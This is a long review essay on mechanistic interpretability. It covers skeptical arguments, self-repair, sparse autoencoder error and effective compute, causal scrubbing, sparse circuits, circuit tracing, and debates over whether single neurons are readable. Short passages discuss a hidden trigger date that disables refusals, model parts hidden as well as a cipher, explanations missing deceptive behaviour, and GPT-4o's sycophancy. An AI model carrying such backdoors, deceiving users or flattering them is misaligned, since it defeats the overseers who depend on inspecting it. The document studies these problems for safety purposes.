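The first premise is based on comparisons with other complex systems. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a driver often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences went into the decision. They argue that if people cannot explain their own choices, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of an AI of similar complexity. They add that nobody has shown that AI reasoning consists of steps a person could understand.

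Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He thinks they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. The comparison with weather is also weak in one respect, because researchers can measure every part of a network and rerun it with one part changed, as they did when they replaced Texas with California in the Dallas example. Meteorologists cannot do this with the atmosphere.

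Weather forecasters would not want a list of every molecule in the atmosphere, because nobody could use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers can already observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any value, and they still do not understand it. This access lets them test an explanation quickly, but it does not guarantee that a short one exists.

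In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter S. Park makes a related argument from computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating the time in between, but ecologists generally cannot predict what an invasive species will do. Park expects advanced AI systems acting in the world to resemble the invasive species, so the most efficient way to predict one would be to run it in the exact environment where it will act. Simplified models could still make reliable predictions, but only about a few things.

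Several commenters on the essay thought this proved less than it seemed to. One accepted that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, without running it, but said that someone who knew roughly how it works could predict that it would win. A rough understanding may likewise be enough to answer "Is this model deceptive?" Another commenter said that the argument would apply equally to people, yet knowing a person's goals is very useful for predicting what they will do, however complex their brain is. A third objected to treating predictability as all or nothing. Simplified models work well in new situations in chemistry but badly in ecology, and the commenter thought it was too early to know which field interpretability would resemble.

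Park's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, which spent $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain from its neurons up. He thinks it failed because brains are irreducible. A commenter who had worked in neuroscience suggested that bad management and hype might explain the failure just as well. Neuroscientists also lack much of what interpretability researchers have, such as a complete wiring diagram, the exact learning rule, the training data and identical copies to experiment on.

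Park accepts that a detailed causal understanding may be possible with enough time, but mainly doubts it will come soon enough. That is a forecast about the pace of research, which no theorem about complexity can settle. His point about environments is harder to answer. Potts's word "closed" fits a network, but not an AI agent that browses the web and works with other agents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that explaining a model may not be enough to explain a complicated system built around it.

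In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram studies very simple models that can still learn and reaches a similar view. He thinks machine learning works by sampling the complexity that simple rules naturally produce, so some of its successes may have no simple explanation.

### Explanations in layers

Biologists deal with complexity by explaining organs in terms of tissues, tissues in terms of cells, and cells in terms of molecules. If each part in such an explanation has ten smaller parts, six levels cover a million parts, but a reader never has to consider more than ten at once. An explanation can therefore be usable even if it is far too long to memorise, which weakens the third premise.

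This works only if someone can understand each level without following everything below it. Vaintrob gives the example of a bridge. Engineers can work out from its beams and rods whether it will stand, because small variations in the metal's crystal structure affect the bridge only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. He thinks networks might separate into levels in the same way, with simple circuits for recalling names at one level and representations of grammar or chess positions at a higher one.

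Nobody has shown that large models separate this cleanly, and Vaintrob thinks it may be hard to prove even if they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that low-level explanations may not combine into higher-level ones. They note that scientists do not know in general whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics.

### Hidden structure and self-repair

Answering one question at a time does not resolve the objection, from a commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, that something elsewhere in the model might overturn the answer. Suppose researchers correctly find that a model refuses to help with burglary because a feature for crime triggers a refusal. They would still be wrong to conclude that the model always refuses if another part of it turns off refusals whenever the prompt contains a certain date.

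In principle, someone could hide part of a model so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a strong cipher. Vaintrob accepts this, but expects training to produce a much narrower range of programs than the weights could represent. Self-repair is a more ordinary problem for researchers who use ablation to find out which parts matter.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) examined language models as they recalled facts and found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated. It also found that late layers of neurons lower the score of the most likely next word. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead it to develop backups.

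*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair in single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The researchers ran the model Pythia-1B on a million tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared each head's direct contribution to a word's score with the change in the score when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text. If a head contributes 3 points but the score falls by only 1, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 2. The researchers found self-repair for many heads in the later layers when they looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. The repair was usually incomplete, so replacing a head's output still caused a small but noticeable change in the score.

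When ablating a part changes little, another part may have taken over its role, and researchers would have to ablate the two together to rule this out. Among 100 parts there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each might behave differently on different inputs. The search may be easier than testing every group, because in *The Hydra Effect* ablating one layer affected only a few later layers.

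Self-repair weakens the claim that a model has no other route to an answer more than it weakens evidence that a mechanism exists. A backup elsewhere in the model would not undo the result of swapping Texas for California, for example. But a claim that a model is safe depends on ruling out other routes.

### Letting AI systems do the explaining

An AI system could store a much longer explanation than a person can remember, and test many more combinations of parts. According to Segerie, Olah has suggested that interpretability may eventually need this kind of automation. People could then ask the AI questions about the full explanation, one at a time.

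People would then have to trust the AI's answers. They could check some answers by asking the AI to predict how the model will respond to a particular change and making that change. They could do this without understanding the full explanation, but it would test only the predictions they thought to ask for. Segerie also worries that an AI able to rewrite GPT-4 as readable code would already be smarter than people, and that others could use the code to build more powerful systems.

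Better memory would not help if a model relied on concepts that people cannot learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts" and argue that interpretability can succeed only if such concepts play a small part in what models do. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, and in its weak form, most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no evidence for either form and ask other researchers to define the principle precisely and try to prove it.

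### Whether engineers need explanations

Some skeptics think AI developers can make progress without explanations, by doing engineering guided by results. Potts replies that this is like saying structural engineers don't need models of wind. He also answers an objection based on Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the claim that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In Potts's example, researchers studied how models represent word order and found better ways to encode it, which helped models handle much longer texts. These methods were general and scaled well, so they did not conflict with Sutton's lesson. But Potts is using "interpretability" broadly here, and the example is not evidence that researchers can explain a whole model.

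Potts found the objection about safety hardest to answer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit to find or fix it. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail.

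### The curve that theory leaves open

Rao defines a curve that would settle much of the dispute over compression. For each length, the curve gives the smallest error that any explanation up to that length can achieve. This error never rises as the length increases, and it reaches zero at the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model. The theory does not determine the curve's shape at shorter lengths for any particular language model.

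If the error of the best explanation falls steeply within a few pages, people could learn most of what a model does. If it stays high until the explanation fills gigabytes, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about whole models, and researchers will have to settle for answers to narrower questions. Nobody can compute this curve exactly, but the measured error of any actual explanation is an upper bound on the error of the best explanation of that length. Researchers also need to know which inputs an explanation gets wrong, because it could be right about 99% of ordinary prompts and still be wrong about every prompt on which the model deceives its user.

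## How closely explanations match the model they describe

Researchers usually measure an explanation's error by substituting the explanation for the part of the model it describes and seeing how much worse the model performs. Ambitious researchers use measurements like this to track their progress. Pragmatists accept the measurements but doubt that anyone knows how useful they are as evidence of progress.

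### Reconstruction error and sparsity

An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features, and researchers evaluate how well it does so by its reconstruction error and sparsity. Reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. Researchers usually divide it by the error of always guessing the average activations, so 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means no better than that guess. One minus this figure is the fraction of variance explained. Sparsity is the number of features active at a time.

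A researcher can lower the error by allowing more active features, but a word with 500 active features is harder to interpret than a word with 30. A larger dictionary also lowers the error, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) points out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could keep a separate feature for every set of activations. It would copy each set perfectly with a single active feature, and nobody would learn anything from it.

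These OpenAI researchers trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4. They set the sparsity exactly by keeping only the strongest few features on each input, instead of penalising the total strength of the features. They also reduced the share of dead features, which never activate, to 7%. Dead features can make an SAE look much larger than it is. For example, only 12 million features were alive in a 34-million-feature SAE that Anthropic trained.

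OpenAI's researchers then fitted a formula for the error, based on the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. The formula includes a minimum error that remains however large the dictionary gets. With 32 active features, this minimum is about 0.2, which means about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that the formula was fitted to a single layer, so the minimum may differ in other layers.

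*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review whose co-authors include Nanda and Lindsey, cites evidence that the part SAEs leave unexplained is not just noise that the model ignores. A simple linear formula can predict much of this error's size and direction from the original activations, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some kinds of structure.

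### Effective compute

A reconstruction error of 0.2 does not show how much the missing fifth affects the model's predictions. To test this, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure the loss on ordinary text.

Many papers report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the SAE with setting all the activations at that layer to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, zeroing the activations raises it to 12, and using the SAE's reconstruction instead raises it to 2.2. The SAE adds 0.2 to the loss while zeroing adds 10, so the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation can get a high score.

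They prefer to ask how much compute someone would need to train a model with the same loss as the damaged one. This is the damaged model's effective compute. To estimate it, researchers can use a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to the compute spent on training it:

L = E + kC^(−0.15)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and k is a constant. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, kC^(−0.15), is the reducible loss. If an SAE multiplies the reducible loss by r, the compute C′ that would give the same result satisfies

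kC′^(−0.15) = r × kC^(−0.15), so C′/C = r^(−1/0.15) ≈ r^(−6.67)

A 10% rise means r = 1.1, and 1.1^(−6.67) is about 0.53. With the substitution, the model performs as if it had received 53% of its training compute, a 47% reduction. The table continues the example above, with E set to 1.5.

| Loss with the SAE | Rise in reducible loss | Loss recovered | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
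| 2.05 | 10% | 99.5% | 53% |
| 2.20 | 40% | 98% | 11% |
| 2.50 | 100% | 95% | 1% |

Converting a rise in loss into compute depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. A 10% rise is equivalent to a 27% cut in compute if the exponent is 0.3, but an 85% cut if it is 0.05. The conversion therefore requires a good scaling law for the model in question, which outside researchers often lack.

When OpenAI's researchers substituted their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the second might think the SAE had captured nearly everything.

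The 10% figure also comes from replacing activations at one layer. Tracing a computation through the whole model requires replacing activations at many layers, and the errors can add up. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that reconstruction errors are too high. They also cite a smaller study of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, in which SAE reconstructions reduced performance by 10% when the SAEs were trained on data for the task and by 40% when they were trained on general text.

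Researchers seldom report effective compute. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) reported it for a method that splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. The only earlier report they knew of was the GPT-4 result. Their figures range from 8% to 82%, depending on how much of the model they let run.

### Errors that don't affect the output

Reducing reconstruction error is not always the best way to preserve a model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. A transcoder is related to the SAE and predicts a layer's output from its input. The Dallas study used a version of it. The paper compared transcoders with a method that keeps only a few of the layer's own neurons and passes their output through a trained linear map.

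The few neurons had a much higher reconstruction error than the transcoder, but they kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Adding more terms to the map lowered the reconstruction error without improving the predictions. The result held on other models. Some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce therefore doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A team that ranked the two methods by reconstruction error would have chosen the one that changed the model's behaviour more.

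*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, for SAEs trained on attention layers, a dictionary of 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000 at the same sparsity. The larger dictionary may have split the layer's activity into less useful pieces.

An explanation can match a model's output and still be wrong about its mechanism, because two different mechanisms can give the same answers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests methods on a model built so that its computation is known in advance. Each layer's output is a sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron, so a researcher can check whether a method finds those vectors. Transcoders had an error 3.8 times lower than SAEs, and the directions they found were also about 53% more similar to the true ones. But the model was designed to be a sum of a few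 parts, and an ordinary language model may not be. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends reporting reconstruction, sparsity, meaning and loss separately, and treats the recovery of a model's true concepts as a separate question.

### Ablation and causal scrubbing

A circuit is a claim about which parts of a model perform a task and what each part does. Researchers test the first half of this claim with two ablations. The circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with everything outside the circuit switched off, and necessary if the model fails with only the circuit switched off.

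The result depends on what "switching off" means. Suppose researchers study how the model tracks a variable's type by comparing pairs of Python programs, one of which defines the variable as a set and the other as a string. If they replace each activation with its value from the other program, they will miss anything the two programs share. Both use the same variable name, so the part of the model that copies the name will look irrelevant even though the task depends on it. Replacing activations with their average over all kinds of text removes the name, which makes the test harder to pass.

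Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also tests the meaning an explanation assigns to each part. If two values of a neuron mean the same thing under the explanation, swapping them must not harm performance. The same applies to replacing the activation of a supposedly irrelevant part with any value it takes on ordinary text.

Suppose someone claims that a neuron shows only whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. Researchers could take two random programs where the string began with a double mark and replace the neuron's value in one with its value from the other. If the model gets worse, the neuron was carrying other information that the model needed. Replacing the value with an average cannot expose this, because the average is the same on every input. Random replacement also tests whether the circuit still works while all the supposedly irrelevant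 parts vary.

### From two dozen heads to a few neurons

In 2022 Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small for identifying indirect objects. Given a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna". *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes the circuit's main steps. Some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others stop the model from choosing the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

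The algorithm is easy to describe, but the circuit has more than two dozen attention heads, and each counts as a single part even though a head can do several jobs at once. Leo Gao contrasted this circuit with the much smaller ones from his group at OpenAI.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, obtained the smaller circuits by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily split a computation with hundreds of others, so this training favors keeping each computation in one place.

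The models learned from Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, while holding everything outside the circuit at its average over the training data. The circuits were also necessary, since removing their few parts severely damaged performance.

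The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even in this example most of their connections do something else.

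The 2022 circuit came from a different model and performed a different task, so the paper's other comparison is fairer. The researchers ran the same search on the same tasks in a sparse model and an ordinary model with equal loss on the training data. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

The researchers also used one circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and closes a list with two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake. These predictions are better evidence than a low loss on the original task, because the researchers derived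 them from the mechanism and could easily have been wrong.

The circuits still do not fully pass causal scrubbing. To test the first condition, Gao and colleagues forced every neuron in a circuit to take one of only two values, which worked on some tasks but not others. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to meet than the test with averages. They say some form of causal scrubbing will ultimately be necessary for full confidence in a circuit.

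Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Gao adds that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

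The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They hope instead to build a series of sparse models, up to the level of GPT-3, and look for mechanisms that recur in ordinary models.

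The researchers also trained a new sparse model to match an existing ordinary one, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example worked less well. Researchers might one day use the method to explain a small but important part of an existing model, such as what makes it refuse a request, without building a sparse version of the whole model.

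### Circuit tracing and its error terms

Anthropic chose to work on large existing models and accept a less exact account. *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, describes the method behind the Dallas graph. Researchers build a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the layers of neurons. Each transcoder feature takes the activations at one layer as input and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, which shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow.

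The replacement model often disagrees with the original. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, reports that with the largest transcoder, the two models agree on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. To explain a particular prompt, researchers therefore make a local version that corrects the mistakes. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the layer's true output minus the transcoder's output.

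With these corrections, the local model always gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so this agreement is no evidence that the explanation is good. A useless transcoder that gave 0 would have an error term of 10, and the total would still be right. Researchers have to look at how much of the answer passes through features with a known meaning and how much through error terms. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* includes error terms in its graphs alongside features and input tokens, so users can see how much the error terms contribute. Sharkey and colleagues call error terms an inadequate solution because these terms contain everything the method failed to explain.

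The graph has a second gap because its attention patterns are fixed. It can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Later work at Anthropic traced some attention patterns to pairs of features. Gao and colleagues say this made progress, but that the resulting attention circuits are usually not simple because many heads contribute to them. They also point out that the general connections between features are noisy, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt.

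Anthropic's researchers estimate that these graphs succeed on about a quarter of prompts, but they say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely. The figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), published when the company released the tools that May, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps.

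### Parameter decomposition

SAEs describe a model's activations, and transcoders imitate its layers with a different kind of network. Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into simple pieces. Each piece detects one pattern in a layer's input and writes one pattern to its output. The pieces and a small remainder add up to the original weights. The aim is for the model to need only a few pieces on any given input.

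Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to predict which pieces the model needs. They then switch off the others, wholly or partly, and penalise any change in the output. They require the output to stay the same whichever combination of unneeded pieces is removed. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an answer and another subtracts 3. Removing either one alone changes the answer, but a test that only removed both together would count them as unneeded. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers try random ones and also search for those that change the output most.

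The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces in total, and about 205 for each token. To find effective compute, they looked for the point in the model's own training when its loss matched the loss obtained using these pieces.

| Pieces left running | Loss | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
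| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% shows that the pieces add up to nearly the whole model, but not which ones matter, because all of them are left running. The 8–12% for the needed pieces alone is the closest equivalent to the result for an SAE's few active features. It is about the same as the GPT-4 result and covers every layer of the model rather than one, but the model is tiny compared with GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that effective compute is hard to compare between models that may not have used their training compute equally well.

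The pieces withstood a short search for damaging combinations but not a long one. The researchers measured the change in output using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence from the original model's output was 0.8 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that an explanation need not survive every possible attack, but someone looking for hidden behaviour would worry that a combination of supposedly unneeded pieces can change the output so much.

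Parameter decomposition preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives, although parameter decomposition still performed better on tests that differed from its training. As a demonstration, the researchers used what they had learned about the parts to change by hand how the model predicts emotions.

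Scaling the method up has been difficult. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai trained it on one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B and asked a language model to spot which of five text examples belonged to a different piece from the other four. The language model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. With their version of the method, which ties each piece to a feature in the activations, the score was 62%. They also ran their version on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, they recovered known steps of the indirect-object circuit without training on labels for those steps.

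Cao and colleagues made the parts much easier to read. However, they left out the training objective that requires unneeded parts to be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects, and they decomposed one matrix at a time. Their results show that the approach can find readable parts in larger models, but not that these parts reproduce a whole large model.

### What a lower error is worth

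Gao sees the zero scores on the strictest tests as room to improve. The sparse circuits passed the test that uses averages, and the next steps would be random replacement and then full causal scrubbing. Gao compares the field to research on AI capabilities, which has advanced quickly even though AGI is hard to define.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind considers perfect reconstruction highly unrealistic, and objects that nobody knows what reducing the error without eliminating it would be useful for. Expressing the error as effective compute partly addresses this objection by making the number easier to understand, but it doesn't show which abilities are missing. A model with 10% of GPT-4's compute would still write good English and know many facts, so the SAE may have kept the main structure and lost thousands of small refinements.

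The team believes that networks in general have some clear structure that drives most of their behaviour and a long tail of messy rules that also improve their predictions. Researchers have succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the tail. If the team is right, a method could score badly on effective compute and still explain what a developer needs to know.

Average loss is also a poor guide to the tail, which matters more to someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour. Suppose an explanation omits a mechanism that acts on one token in a million, and this adds 5 points to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by 0.000005. In the example with a reducible loss of 0.5, that is equivalent to losing less than 0.01% of effective compute. An explanation could therefore score 99.99% and still omit the mechanism a safety team was looking for. This is a reason to prefer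 Gao's stricter tests, especially those that search for the worst case, over further small reductions in average error.

There is some evidence that lowering an SAE's error brings other benefits, but this depends partly on how researchers lower it. When OpenAI's researchers did so by making their SAEs larger, single features generally became better at recognising 61 known properties of text, such as its sentiment or language. When they instead allowed more features to be active at once, simple descriptions of when a feature fires became less accurate.

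The bracket circuit comes closer to what Nanda's team wants, since the team accepts a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as a test of understanding. Gao's researchers predicted a failure from a mechanism and then found it in ordinary models as well. But the task was trivial, and Nanda's team gives little weight to results on tiny models unless they have a convincing link to a larger goal. The team would be more impressed if researchers predicted a failure that mattered in a model people use, and if methods with lower error produced such predictions more often than methods with higher error.

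## Whether single neurons can be read

Researchers built SAEs and transcoders because they believed that a network's own neurons were too tangled to read. In his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that this belief rests on a mistake he helped to make. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that gave the field its best-known examples of superposition. If he is right, researchers have spent years training second networks to untangle neurons they could have studied directly. Since the essay came out, people have argued less about his measurements than about what they mean.

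### A neuron for cats and cars

The most famous of these examples is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese technology news site's account of the essay, adds that the neuron fires for fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats. Round things such as balls and wheels push its output in the opposite direction.

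The earlier interpretation came partly from the tools. To see what a neuron responded to, researchers used to adjust an image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 was trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so this tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's group made the artificial images activate the network along the same paths as real photographs, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron.

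Almost any two objects share some shape, so someone looking for a common property will usually find one. The flames and water jets make the new reading more convincing, because they fit "V shapes" and nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". A harder test would be to show the neuron plain drawn Vs, as Olah and colleagues showed curve neurons artificial curves.

The other example was a circuit in which a car detector fed into several neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car among these neurons so that later layers could read it back out. Cammarata now says nothing reads it back out. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team traced and ablated the circuit and found that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as a car does from the front.

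Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example. That weakens the old case even if his new reading is wrong, since a single circuit was weak evidence for a claim about networks in general. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues still show that superposition can happen, but not how much of it happens in a network trained on real data.

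### InceptionV1 retrained

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. He kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with design changes that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The small ones have a single neuron for cars, and the large ones have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

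The retraining shows that a network can classify photographs well without unreadable neurons. It doesn't show why the original network had them, because a better architecture might have removed the pressure to use superposition. Leiphone describes a more direct experiment, in which Cammarata cut one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, these ten neurons should have been unreadable, but all of them were readable, and each covered a broader category than before. One, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

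This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy models, features overlapped only when each was rarely present. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the toy models would predict little overlap in a layer of curve detectors. Squeezing a late layer, whose neurons respond to rarer things, would be a better test.

Cammarata attributes neurons that still look polysemantic to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things as it learns. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up firing for "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the least legible neurons he could find, they too were expanding to related features.

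Under superposition, knowing one thing a neuron responds to is almost no help in predicting the others, whereas under recursive generalization a researcher can in principle trace how they connect. But a long enough chain of reasonable steps can connect nearly anything. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that responds first to rapeseed flowers, then extends to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who sees only the final neuron cannot guess that path. Such a neuron shows how Cammarata's claim could stretch "readable" too far, as Neel Nanda thinks it does, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

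### From 1.7% to 90%

Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B, an open language model, multiply two numbers together, so their output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two signs of a neuron's activation, called its poles, can mean different things. Cammarata's most quoted estimate, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

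An OpenAI project that Cammarata himself started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their scale, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure the field's rate of progress, since the models, the tools and the thing being counted all changed. Counting poles instead of whole neurons can raise the figure by itself. If every neuron in a model detected boats when positive and French when negative, the share with a single function would be 100% for poles and 0% for neurons.

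The figure also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations a researcher examines. One neuron fires strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for MAGA hats and people around him. Another fires for the Titanic, and more weakly for voyages in general and steam engines. Poor tools can also lower the figure. The Titanic neuron appeared to have several unrelated functions when analyzed with a tool that covered only the preceding text, because the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

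Cammarata says he once removed the number but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without one. When he counted only strong activations in smaller sets that he examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He treats any such score as a rough guide and cares more about why things share a neuron.

### Removing the weakest activations

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a more technical study on 10 November. Tigges and colleagues list three reasons why single neurons might have been hopeless to interpret. They might rarely do anything identifiable, they might fire strongly on inputs too varied for a short description, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire. The study tests each possibility on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

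This model is a mixture of experts. Each layer's neurons are divided into groups, or experts, and a router picks a few groups for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have a total of 4,096 neurons. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

How bad that is depends on where the loss started. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is a lot worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, and prefers to express such losses as training compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model's loss was 2.0 and that a perfect predictor would still have a loss of 1.7. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058, or about 19% of the reducible loss of 0.3. With the scaling exponent of 0.15 used earlier for GPT-4's SAE,

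C′/C = (0.358/0.3)^(−1/0.15) ≈ 0.31

so the pruned model would perform like one trained with 31% of the compute. All three inputs are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the perfect predictor's loss were 1.5, the pruned model would keep 48% of its compute. If it were 1.7 and the exponent were 0.05, it would keep 3%.

The 31% is hard to compare directly with the 10% that GPT-4 kept with an SAE at a single layer. It is better, even though Tigges and colleagues pruned the experts in every layer, but they did not prune attention or a shared expert that runs on every token. They also kept the exact activations of hundreds of neurons per layer, whereas an SAE has to rebuild its layer from a dictionary.

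The test shows that the model relies mainly on its strongest activations. It does not measure whether anyone can understand those activations, since 320 unreadable neurons could produce the prediction just as well.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later neurons use its output, to find out what the strong activations do. They grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They concede that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

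The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one in plain language. Given only a neuron's description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which the neuron fired.

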